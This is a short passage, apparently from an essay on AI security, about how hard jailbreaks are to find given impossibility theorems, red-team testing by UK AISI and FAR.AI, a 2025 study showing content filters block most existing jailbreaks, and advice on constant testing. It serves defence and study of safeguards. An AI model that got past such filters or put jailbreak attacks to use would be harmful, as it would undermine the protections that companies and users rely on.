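The impossibility theorems prove that holes exist, but none of them shows whether an attacker would need ten queries or ten billion to find one. For that, a company still has to rely on estimates from people who try to break the system, such as the testers at UK AISI and FAR.AI. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that current filters can often block most existing jailbreaks, especially those not designed to get past a filter. This is evidence about unskilled attackers rather than adaptive ones, but a company faces many unskilled attackers. Vassilev recommends constant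 testing, frequent updates and quick recovery, with the aim of making new attacks too expensive for attackers.
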